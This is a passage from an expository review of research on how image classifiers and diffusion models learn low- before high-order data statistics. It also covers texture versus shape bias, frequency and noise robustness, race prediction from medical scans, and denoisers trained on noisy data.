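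Further terms bring in higher-order cumulants, which measure the part of the higher-order relations that means and covariances do not already determine. In a Gaussian distribution they are all zero. Refinetti and colleagues tested the calculation on artificial data in which two of the coordinates fall inside one of two rectangles, depending on the class, and the rest are noise. A straight line can separate the rectangles perfectly, but neither the mean difference nor Fisher's rule finds it. The fourth-order cumulant turns the line towards the perfect one. (The third-order term adds nothing here because the data are symmetric.)

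The neuron's decision boundary remains a straight line throughout training, but that line becomes the best one for an increasingly accurate description of the data. When the experimenters replaced each rectangle with a Gaussian cloud of the same mean and covariance, the neuron stopped at Fisher's rule, whereas on the real rectangles it kept improving until it made no errors.

### Training on imitations of photographs

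In deep networks the expansion breaks down early in training, so Refinetti and colleagues tested the conjecture by experiment. They built several imitations of CIFAR-10 and trained copies of ResNet-18 on them, always from the same initial weights. They then tested every copy on real CIFAR-10 photographs and compared it with a copy trained on real ones. Each imitation was good enough for a while:

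| Training images | What they share with CIFAR-10 | Steps with the same test accuracy as real training | Images seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian distribution per class | means and covariances only | about 50 | 6,400 |
| One generative adversarial network (an older kind of generator) per class | also some higher-order relations | about 1,000 | 128,000 |
| A diffusion model, with labels from another classifier | more of them, with sharper images | about 2,000 | 256,000 |

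CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, so the Gaussian images worked as well as real ones for about the first eighth of the first pass through the data. Up to that point, the network had gained no accuracy from anything in the photographs beyond their means and covariances. The full training run lasted 200 passes, or about 78,000 steps, so all of this happened in the first few percent of training.

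The result held for a fully connected two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The two-layer network performed better on real photographs after training on the Gaussian images than after training on those from the adversarial networks, even though the latter look more like photographs. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that exact means and covariances help such a simple network more than realistic higher-order structure does.

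Subgroups within a class, each with its own mean and covariance, do not seem to explain why training on the Gaussian imitation stops matching training on real images. The researchers tested this by merging the ten classes into two, one of them made up of cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses. Imitating each merged class with five Gaussians instead of one did not make the match last longer, though it led to higher final accuracy.

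The experiment supports the early part of the order better than the rest. Nobody can make an imitation that has the right third-order cumulants and no higher ones, because any distribution other than a Gaussian has infinitely many non-zero cumulants. The adversarial networks and the diffusion model add relations of many orders at once, so the experiment cannot show that networks learn relations among three pixels before relations among four. Equal accuracy is also weaker evidence than equal predictions, because two networks can each classify 30% of the photographs correctly without getting the same photographs right.

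### Training on photographs, testing on fakes

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training a network on real images and testing it on artificial ones at many points during training. Their results are more direct evidence about ordinary models because nothing about the training was artificial.

They motivate the test with a Taylor expansion of the network's error $\mathcal{L}$ around the mean image. For a single pixel with mean $\mu$, it reads

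$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(x)]=\mathcal{L}(\mu)+\frac{\mathcal{L}''(\mu)}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2]+\frac{\mathcal{L}'''(\mu)}{6}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3]+\dots$$

The factorials in the denominators make the high-order terms small at first, and these terms become important only after training makes the corresponding derivatives large. This is a plausibility argument, and Belrose and colleagues do not present it as a proof.

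If a network uses only means and covariances, changing those of an image should change its predicted class. To test this, the team edited images of class $P$ so that, as a group, they had the mean and covariance of class $Q$:

$$T(x)=A\,(x-\mu_P)+\mu_Q,\qquad A=\Sigma_P^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\,\Sigma_Q\,\Sigma_P^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_P^{-1/2}.$$

For a single pixel, $A$ is the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the edit shifts and stretches the pixel's values. With many pixels, $A$ also changes how they vary together, and it is chosen to alter the images as little as possible on average. An airplane image edited to have the statistics of truck images keeps much of its higher-order structure.

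Belrose and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the network chose the class whose statistics they had added to the image. A network that ignored the edit would score far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it would keep choosing the original class. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, chose the new class for over 40% of the edited CIFAR-10 images after 1,024 training steps.

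A milder edit gave each pixel the range of values it has in the other class and mostly preserved the relations between pixels. An image of a Pekinese edited to match goldfish still obviously shows a dog, though its fur is reddish and the grass is slightly darker. Even so, the CIFAR-10 networks tended to assign such images to the other class between roughly 16 and 4,096 training steps, most strongly at about 512.

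The other test removes information. If a network uses only means and covariances, it should do just as well on fake images that match the real ones in those statistics and are otherwise as random as possible. Such images come from a maximum-entropy distribution, which is Gaussian when pixel values have no limits. The team also made fakes that respect the limits on pixel values, and simpler ones in which every pixel varies independently.

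Accuracy on the fakes rose early in training and later fell. As the conjecture predicts, it peaked earlier and lower on fakes with independent pixels than on fakes that also had the right covariances. On some collections, a few networks were temporarily more accurate on independent-pixel fakes than on real images. This is likely because independent variation averages out over many pixels, as replacement noise does, whereas whole regions of a real image are brighter or darker together.

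By the end of training, accuracy on the fakes had often dropped below chance, so the trained networks need more than means and covariances to recognise a class. They may still use those statistics, however. The fakes have no proper outlines, and a network that has come to rely on outlines may output almost any class when there are none.

Digits and clothing were exceptions, with very little decline. People can clearly recognise fake MNIST digits made from means and covariances, while fake CIFAR-10 images look nothing like airplanes, cats or ships. Low-order statistics already describe much of what a centred "7" looks like. This is another reason not to assume that the noised-digit results carry over to photographs.

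The CIFAR-10 fakes also show that people and networks can need quite different information to recognise an image. Early in training, the networks classified these fakes well above chance, although no person could recognise them.

### The same order in diffusion models

Diffusion models seem to learn the mean and covariance of their training images before more complex statistics, as classifiers do, even though a classifier can ignore anything that does not help it tell the classes apart. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a diffusion model on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, then tested it on real images and on synthetic Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance. For about the first 1,000 steps, or two passes through the data, the model removed noise equally well from both. After that, it did better on the real images.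 They found the same order when they repeated the experiment with 100,000 photographs of celebrities.

A linear denoiser would perform equally well on both. Its squared error involves only pixels and products of two pixels, so the average error depends only on means and covariances. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) proves that a diffusion model with a linear denoiser generates a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of its training data. Two collections that share these statistics therefore lead to the same generated images, even if the collections look completely different. A model at this stage has learned the mean and covariance of the real images, but its samples would look like the unrecognisable CIFAR-10 fakes.

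Bardone and colleagues also explain why higher-order relations should take longer to learn. They use artificial data with $d$ coordinates that look like Gaussian noise except in two directions. The data vary more along the first direction than elsewhere, which can be detected from the covariance. The variance along the second is the same as in the noise, but the values cluster around two points, which can be detected only from fourth-order statistics. A denoiser with a single neuron starts with random weights, whose overlap $\alpha$ with any given direction is about $1/\sqrt d$. Near the start, the push towards the high-variance direction is proportional to $\alpha$, and the push towards the clustered one is proportional to $\alpha^3$. With $d=1{,}024$, the number of pixels in a 32-by-32 greyscale image, $\alpha$ is about 0.03 and $\alpha^3$ is about 0.00003.

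The neuron therefore needs a little more than $d$ examples to find the high-variance direction and at least about $d^3$ to find the other. For $d=1{,}024$, $d^3$ is about a billion, while the real diffusion model began to use higher-order relations after only about 100,000 images. Bardone and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to having isolated the two signals from each other. If the signals tend to occur together, finding one helps the neuron find the other, and both take roughly $d$ examples, provided the neuron's starting weights point the right way. This seems closer to photographs, in which broad shapes and the edges around them usually appear together.

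### Does the order come from the network or from the pictures?

All the experiments on photographs and digits have a possible confound. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that networks may simply learn the most common patterns in their training data. Low-order statistics would then come first because nature, or the way people collect data, happens to produce many patterns that low-order statistics describe well. They also warn against confusing the distributional simplicity bias, which concerns the statistics of the data, with spectral bias, which is a network's tendency to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones.

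Experiments on artificial data give some evidence that the network itself affects the order of learning. *Sliding down the stairs* (2024) trained a two-layer network on data with one signal in the mean, one in the covariance and one in the higher-order cumulants. Their strengths were 1, 5 and 10, so the higher-order signal was nominally the strongest. The network still learned it last, after a long period with no improvement. Strengths of different orders aren't strictly comparable, but the result is hard to explain if networks just learn the strongest pattern first.

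Random starting weights are another possible cause. A neuron with random weights adds up many pixels, and such sums tend to be nearly Gaussian whatever the pixels look like, which could hide higher-order relations at the start of training. Refinetti and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, whose weights were large and far from random. It learned CIFAR-10 faster but still learned the statistics in the same order.

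The images also affect learning, especially its speed. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) split images into waves and separated each wave's amplitude (its strength) from its phase (where its crests fall). For textures that look much the same everywhere, the amplitudes determine the covariances and the phases carry the higher-order relations. They trained a small network to tell cotton from lace and tested it on images with the phases of the two classes swapped. The swap made no difference early in training but later made the network perform worse, which means the network had begun to use phases.

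When they then gave every wave in the training images the same amplitude, learning started much later. When they gave both classes the same realistic amplitudes, learning was considerably faster, even though in both cases only the phases could distinguish the classes. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs sorted into ten broad classes, and another trained on CIFAR-100, behaved the same way. Because power in photographs falls with frequency, a few strong slow waves account for most of the variation. Ricci and colleagues argue that a network finds these waves quickly and then has far fewer directions in which to look for higher-order relations. They prove that a single neuron needs about $N^3$ examples when the spectrum is flat, where $N$ is the number of pixels. For a falling spectrum they derive a figure not much larger than $N$, though part of that argument is still a conjecture.

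So Biderman and colleagues are probably right that natural data play a large part, but the order also appears in artificial data designed without that advantage. On the related question of why networks generalise, Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* that training may favour smooth functions, but that this helps only because brightness in real images usually changes slowly within an object. A decisive test would vary the low- and high-order signals independently in large collections of realistic images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review that treats the order as established, notes that researchers seldom manipulate training data at realistic scale because of the cost.

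### Matching the pattern of labels

Most of these experiments measure a classifier's accuracy, a single number that hides which mistakes it makes. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, compare much more of a classifier's behaviour. Let $f(x)$ be the label it gives to image $x$, and let $T$ be any test that turns an image and a label into a number between 0 and 1. The classifier generalises in their sense, for a given family of tests, if every $T$ in the family satisfies

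$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{training set}}\big[T(x,f(x))\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{test set}}\big[T(x,f(x))\big].$$

Ordinary generalisation uses only one test, which returns 1 if the label is wrong and 0 otherwise. Another possible test returns 1 if the image shows a cat and the label is "object".

Nakkiran and Bansal used that test in an experiment on CIFAR-10. They labelled every photograph "animal" or "object" but gave 30% of the cats the wrong label, which made 3% of all labels wrong. They then trained a large convolutional network until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. On new photographs, it classified roughly 30% of cats as objects and made few extra errors on other animals, even though the training labels did not identify which animals were cats.

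A classifier that maximised accuracy would label every cat an animal, since 70% of cats have that label. The trained network's predictions are more like random draws from $p(y\mid x)$. Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that this holds for any grouping of images that the same kind of network could learn to recognise if trained on labels for those groups. A fully connected network did not reproduce the pattern, because it cannot reliably tell cats from dogs. A convolutional network also failed to reproduce it when training stopped before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

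The pattern also appears without deliberate errors. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, classifies 56.5% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, but it correctly identifies whether an image shows a dog 98.4% of the time. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs, and AlexNet calls 20.9% of dogs terriers, though it is often wrong about which ones. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) studies a stronger version of this pattern, which implies that a classifier's confidence is about as trustworthy on new images as on its training images.

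A trained classifier can therefore reproduce a good deal of the relation between groups of images and their labels, more than it could from means and covariances alone. This is only knowledge of $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given an image, not of which images are common.

The classifier may not have extracted any statistics. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the whole training set and gives each new image the label of the most similar stored one. If 30% of the stored cat images have the wrong label, about 30% of new cat images will get the wrong label too. Nakkiran and Bansal prove their conjecture for this classifier under mild assumptions. A match between training and test patterns therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned general features of cats or stored its training images.

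## What classifiers take from fine detail in photographs

A classifier trained on sharp photographs can learn fine detail such as fur, bark and lettering, but researchers disagree about how much it depends on it. Experiments in 2018 and 2019 convinced many that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture, while people rely on shape. A 2025 reassessment reached a different conclusion.

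### Cats with elephant skin

The best-known experiment used images in which shape and texture point to different classes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave a cat the skin of an elephant, for example. They did this with style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. They made 1,280 such images from 16 everyday categories, starting only from pictures that all four networks in the experiment classified correctly. Ten people and the four networks, all trained on ImageNet, then assigned each image to a category. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the shares were:

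| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These shares leave out answers that matched neither. There were many of these, because some images were hard for both people and networks.

The same team also tested plain silhouettes and outline drawings, and the networks did much worse than people on both. That could be because the networks had never trained on drawings. The conflict images look more like photographs, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

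Convolutional networks can also learn to classify by shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape in 81% of its decisions, compared with 22% for one trained on photographs. It also had the right class among its five highest-ranked, out of 1,000, for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, compared with 92.9% for the network trained on photographs. So a network can do fairly well on photographs without having trained on their natural textures. But the network trained on photographs had the right class in its top five for only 16.4% of the repainted images.

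### How far small patches go

Networks trained on ImageNet may learn to use texture because small patches of its photographs contain so much information about the class. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNet, a network that gathers evidence for each class only from small patches of a fixed size and ignores how the patches are arranged. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the right class was among its top five predictions for 87.6% of photographs.

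Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested BagNets on photographs, and then did the same with the repainted images. By the five-guess measure, for which random guessing gives 0.5%, the accuracies were:

| Network | Photographs | Repainted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (whole image) | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

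A 9-by-9 patch has 81 of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a typical ImageNet input. It can show a bit of fur but hardly the outline of a cat. A classifier can still identify most photographs from many such patches, as long as the natural textures are there.

BagNets show that local detail is enough to classify a large part of ImageNet, but not that an ordinary network, which can use the whole image, works the same way. Brendel and Bethge suspect that it largely does, and that deep networks improved on older patch-based classifiers mostly through better fine-tuning. A 33-pixel patch can contain an eye or a beak, so a classifier that uses only local detail can still use shapes.

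### Removing one feature at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to several features of the cat-and-elephant design. Style transfer carried over colours and pieces of contour along with the texture. It also spread the texture over the background, so a network that adds up evidence across the image received more evidence for the texture class. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

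Their alternative is to weaken one kind of feature at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They tested 12 networks and 20 people on 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, with the people choosing from written category names. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up the parts of objects. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces and largely preserves strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale. The table gives accuracy for each network, and for the people as a group, as a percentage of their accuracy on the original photographs.

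| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (trained on images with text) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

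Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. The two ResNet-50 rows support part of this conclusion, because the same architecture with a better training recipe lost much less from the 6-by-6 shuffle. However, some modern recipes cut out or rearrange parts of the training images, so those networks may have lost less because their training included similar damage, as the team acknowledges.

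The columns are also hard to compare because the treatments were not equally strong. By the team's measurements, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A network that keeps 80% of its accuracy when it loses half the texture might keep much less with no texture at all. A stronger filter would remove more texture, but it would also damage shape. Gaussian blur reduced texture to 35% and shape to 66%.

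### Why the two tests disagree

The two results can both be true of the same network. Suppose a classifier adds up points for each class, with texture contributing two points and shape contributing one. It labels every cat with elephant skin an elephant, by two points to one, so the conflict test shows a complete preference for texture. If the texture is removed from an ordinary photograph of a cat, shape still contributes one point to "cat" and no other class gets any, so the classifier makes no extra errors and the removal test shows no reliance on texture. The conflict test measures which cue determines the label when the two indicate different classes, which rarely happens in ordinary photographs. The removal test measures whether the classifier remains accurate without one of the cues.

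The two teams also distinguish texture from shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as any region with the same statistics throughout, so a picture full of bottles side by side counts as one. Burgert and colleagues would treat the outline of each bottle as local shape.

The size of the shuffled pieces suggests that the dispute is partly about terminology. A 6-by-6 grid cuts a 224-pixel image into pieces about 37 pixels wide. If a 33-pixel window can start at any pixel, only about 2% of its positions fall entirely inside one piece. Shuffling would therefore disturb nearly everything that a BagNet with 33-pixel patches uses. A network that depended on eyes, wheels and patches of patterned fur, and did not use the whole outline, would probably do badly on this test too. The 3-by-3 grid leaves more than 40% of such windows intact, and the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy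 on it. Both studies' results are consistent with a network that depends heavily on patterns a few dozen pixels across, which one team calls texture and the other calls local shape.

What networks rely on also varies with the kind of image, so a general claim is unlikely to hold for all kinds. When Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on medical images, removing colour harmed performance the most on most of the collections. Reducing texture did far more harm on satellite and aerial images than on everyday photographs. This makes sense for classes such as fields and residential areas, which have no characteristic outline.

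### Filtered photographs

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs with most spatial frequencies removed. A network classified more than 30% of the photographs correctly when only the lowest frequencies were left, although the images looked like blobs of colour. Accuracy was above 50% with only the high frequencies, which carry fine detail, even though the pattern was so faint that the team had to amplify it to make it visible in print.

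These networks trained on filtered images, so the results show that each band contains information about the class, but not that a network trained on intact photographs uses it.

A less extreme filter gives a better idea of how much accuracy requires fine detail. The team put a low-pass filter in front of a ResNet-50 and trained the two together. The filter kept a central square of 45 by 45 frequencies, about 4% of those in a 224-pixel image. The network classified 70.8% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.2% without the filter. It can therefore get most of its ImageNet accuracy from low frequencies, which also contain most of a photograph's power.

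Yin and colleagues added a single wave to each test photograph and measured an ordinary network's errors, repeating the test with waves of many frequencies. The network made many more errors with waves of all but the lowest frequencies. So it is sensitive to fine detail, even though it could classify most photographs without that detail. Part of this sensitivity may arise because such waves do not occur in photographs.

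### What noise training changes

Since noise hides fine detail first, a network trained on noisy photographs should rely more on coarse patterns (low spatial frequencies). Yin and colleagues tested this by adding fresh Gaussian noise of varying strength at every training step. They measured accuracy on clean photographs and on several kinds of damaged ones, averaged over five levels of damage. One kind was shot noise, which imitates the grain of pictures taken in poor light.

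| Test images | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, noise training | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 42.9% | 68.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 57.2% | 47.4% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 44.5% | 35.8% |

Training with noise made networks much better at classifying noisy images but considerably worse on foggy and low-contrast ones. Fog and low contrast mainly change an image's low frequencies, so this result would be expected if noise training makes a network depend more on those frequencies. In tests that added a wave of a single frequency to each image, the noise-trained networks tolerated high frequencies much better than ordinary networks did, and the very lowest frequencies slightly less well.

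Frequency alone doesn't explain how well a classifier handles corrupted images. Yin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with added noise that had the same spectrum as fog, and accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3% instead of rising. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies make up so much of a photograph. Fog also has a structure that random noise with the same spectrum lacks.

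The harm in fog is also avoidable. A network trained with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image alterations, reached 94.6% accuracy on foggy CIFAR-10 images and 96.9% on clean ones. Under shot noise it reached 78.3%, which is better than ordinary training but well below noise training. Later work is consistent with these results. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes the loss of clean accuracy to networks discarding high-frequency features. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) adds waves of many frequencies to a varied mixture of alterations and reports a network much less sensitive to disturbances across the whole spectrum.

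A classifier can learn to classify blurred photographs well when only a small share of its training images are blurred, and the same is true of noise. In CIFAR-10 experiments that Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues published in January 2026, a ResNet-18 trained on clean photographs correctly classified about 93% of clean test photographs but only about 20% of heavily blurred ones. When 10 to 20% of the training photographs had the same blur, accuracy on blurred photographs rose above 80%. With milder blur, it reached about 90%.

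Replacing a fifth of the pixels in every training photograph hardly lowered accuracy on clean photographs, but heavily blurring every training photograph lowered it much more. This is probably because replacement noise leaves four-fifths of the pixels unchanged, so a network can still learn fine detail, whereas blur weakens the fine detail in every image. Sharp photographs would also be unlike any in the blurred training set.

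### When one kind of noise prepares a network for another

A network trained on one kind of noise can fail on another that looks much the same to people. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks from scratch on photographs from 16 categories, with one type of distortion for each network. The networks consistently beat people on the distortion they had trained on. But a network trained with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing on images with uniform noise, which adds a random value to every pixel.

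In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) found better transfer between types of noise. Their networks trained on Gaussian noise also did well on salt-and-pepper noise. The networks had already been trained on clean ImageNet photographs, and the noise training included clean photographs too. Either of these, or the choice of noise types, could explain the difference. In a small test, the noise-trained network also did better than the ordinary one on 102 pictures of vehicles in rain, snow or fog, and it did no worse on pictures taken in clear weather.

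That transfer did not extend in either direction between pixel-by-pixel noise and smoother noise whose power falls with frequency as it does in photographs. A single network could learn to handle both if it trained on both.

Jang and colleagues also compared networks with people. They measured the signal level, on a scale from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image, at which accuracy reached 50%:

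| | Pixel noise | Smoother noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people (average) | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Eight ordinary networks (average) | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People needed much less signal than ordinary networks. Pixel noise was the easier of the two kinds of noise for people, but the harder for seven of the eight networks. This seems odd, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of the pixel noise and leaves most of the object. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (2024) raised one possible explanation, that ordinary networks depend on high-frequency texture, which pixel noise damages most.

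After training on both kinds of noise, VGG-19 needed less signal than any of the 20 people, and like them, it did better with pixel noise. Its thresholds also became better predictors of which photographs people find hard. Their correlation with human thresholds rose from 0.24 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 between two groups of people.

Noise training hardly improved the noise tolerance of this network's first few layers, which detect simple features such as edges. The tolerance built up in the middle and later layers, where each unit combines information from a larger area. The network seems to have learned to pool evidence over larger regions, as the fully connected networks in the noised-digit experiments did when they averaged over the pixels of an enlarged digit. Because the first layers changed so little in their tolerance, the network had not just learned to blur its input at the start.

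Networks trained at only one noise level became worse at classifying clean photographs, and adding clean photographs to the training set prevented this. Even then, training went badly once the signal level of the noisy photographs was as low as 0.1. Multi-layer perceptrons learned centred digits from far weaker signals. This difference fits the earlier argument that objects are harder to learn from noisy images when their position varies, but the two experiments also differ in architecture and training, so they can't confirm it.

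### Scans that people cannot read

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race using only X-rays and other scans, which radiologists did not think contained this information. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a network scores a random patient from the group in question higher than a random patient outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the best networks had AUCs between about 0.97 and 0.99, and they did nearly as well on X-rays from other hospitals.

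The team then degraded the X-rays in several ways. It matters which networks trained on the degraded images, and the 2021 preprint of the study, *Reading Race* by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, gives the details:

| Change to the X-rays | New training on changed images? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Only a middle-to-high frequency band kept | Yes | 0.84 |
| Reduced to 160 by 160 pixels | Yes | 0.95 to 0.96 |
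| Reduced to 4 by 4 pixels | Yes | 0.63 to 0.66 |
| Only one of nine square patches kept | Yes | 0.60 to 0.88, depending on the patch |
| Gaussian noise added | No | 0.74 to 0.80 in the text, 0.64 to 0.72 in a supplementary table |
| Blurred | No | 0.64 to 0.72 in the text, 0.59 to 0.64 in the same table |

The high-pass filter removed so much of the broad structure that the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were looking at X-rays, yet networks trained on these images still predicted race well. As with the filtered ImageNet photographs, this shows that the fine detail contains the information needed for the prediction, though a network trained on intact X-rays might rely on something else.

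The tests with noise and blur come closer to showing what such a network uses, because it had trained on the original X-rays. Its AUC was 0.93 to 0.94 on those, and it lost a good deal of accuracy on the noisy and blurred versions. The preprint's text and table give different figures for the loss, and the published article repeats those in the text. Either way, the tests don't support the idea that noise has no effect on a network trained on clean scans. They also can't show whether accuracy fell because the network relied on the damaged detail or because it was unfamiliar with damaged scans.

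Nobody has identified what the networks detect. Body-mass index, breast density and recorded diagnoses each predicted race poorly, with AUCs of at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached only about 0.65. The signal came from more than one part of the X-ray, although the bottom row of patches contained much less of it than the top row.

A network may also learn this information without being trained to predict it. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, kept everything except its final layer, and trained a new final layer to predict race. The AUC was between 0.80 and 0.86. The network's internal features therefore contained information about race, though its diagnoses may not have depended on it. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that diagnostic models use this information, because earlier studies found that such models work less well for some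 racial groups, but their own experiments did not test this.

The finding may not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos but predicted race much less accurately, and that the race predictions carried over poorly from one hospital to another. Its experiments suggest that the networks predicted race indirectly, through other characteristics that differ between the groups of patients.

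## Learning to generate clean images from noisy ones

A classifier can do without fine detail when coarse patterns are enough to recognise the class, but a generator has to produce that detail. An ordinary diffusion model trained only on noisy images learns to generate noisy images. Several newer methods can train on noisy images and still generate clean ones, because the collection as a whole contains information about the detail that noise hides in each image.

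### Learning from noisy targets

A denoiser, which estimates the clean image from a noisy one, normally has the clean image as its training target. Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018), in *Noise2Noise*, used a second noisy picture of the same scene instead. Let $x$ be the clean image, $y_1=x+e_1$ the input and $y_2=x+e_2$ the target, where the two errors are independent and average to zero. The squared error of a network $f$ is then

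$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\|f(y_1)-y_2\|^2&=\mathbb{E}\|f(y_1)-x\|^2-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(y_1)-x)\cdot e_2\big]+\mathbb{E}\|e_2\|^2\\&=\mathbb{E}\|f(y_1)-x\|^2+\text{constant}.\end{aligned}$$

The middle term vanishes because $e_2$ averages to zero for any given scene and input, and the last term does not depend on the network. The network that best predicts the noisy targets therefore also best predicts the clean images.

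In practice, denoisers trained with noisy targets did almost as well as those trained with clean ones, scoring 31.61 and 31.63 decibels respectively, where higher is better. Noisy targets can even work better when the number of exposures is limited. Lehtinen and colleagues considered a limit of 2,000 noisy exposures, with 19 of them needed to average out one clean picture. That is enough for 100 scenes with a noisy and a clean picture each, or for 1,000 scenes with two noisy pictures each, and the second option produced the better denoiser.

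The argument fails for replacement noise because the average target is then $(1-p)x$ plus a constant, so training with squared error pulls the output towards grey. Lehtinen and colleagues switched to an error measure that favours the most common value of each pixel, and found little bias even with 90% of the pixels replaced. If $p$ is known, subtracting the constant from the targets and dividing the result by $1-p$ would also work.

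### Removing only the noise one has added

*Lightweight Data-Free Denoising for Detail-Preserving Biomedical Image Restoration* (2025) points out that obtaining two aligned pictures of the same scene is often impractical in biomedical imaging. *Noisier2Noise* (2019) needs only one noisy picture of each scene. It adds more noise to the picture and trains the network to predict the original noisy version. Its results were within half a decibel of Noise2Noise's.

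A diffusion model needs a denoiser for every noise level, and Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis (2024), in *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie*, extended the idea to all levels above that of the data. Consider a single pixel with clean value $X_0$. The dataset contains $X_n$, which is $X_0$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. Training adds independent Gaussian noise and produces $X_t$, whose total noise variance is $\sigma_t^2$. The added noise makes up the fraction

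$$\alpha=\frac{\sigma_t^2-\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_t^2}$$

of that total variance.

The network can learn to remove the added noise, because $X_n$ is available as a target. Nothing in $X_t$ distinguishes the added noise from the original noise. If the two together raised the pixel by some amount, the best guess is that each contributed in proportion to its variance. The expected added noise is therefore $\alpha$ times the expected total noise:

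$$X_t-\mathbb{E}[X_n\mid X_t]=\alpha\,\big(X_t-\mathbb{E}[X_0\mid X_t]\big),$$

and solving for the clean value gives

$$\mathbb{E}[X_0\mid X_t]=X_t-\frac{1}{\alpha}\big(X_t-\mathbb{E}[X_n\mid X_t]\big).$$

If the data noise has variance 0.01 and training adds noise of variance 0.03, the total variance is 0.04 and $\alpha=0.03/0.04=0.75$. If a pixel has the value 0.9 and the network's estimate of $X_n$ is 0.75, the network has removed 0.15. Dividing 0.15 by $\alpha$ gives 0.2 for the total noise in the pixel, so the clean estimate is 0.7.

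We can check this in a case with a known answer. Suppose the clean values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 0.04. Signal and noise then contribute equally to the variance of $X_t$, so the best estimate of $X_0$ is 0.7, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9. The estimate of $X_n$ is 0.75, which is $0.05/0.08$ of the way from 0.5 to 0.9. The identity holds for any distribution of clean values, as long as the noise is Gaussian.

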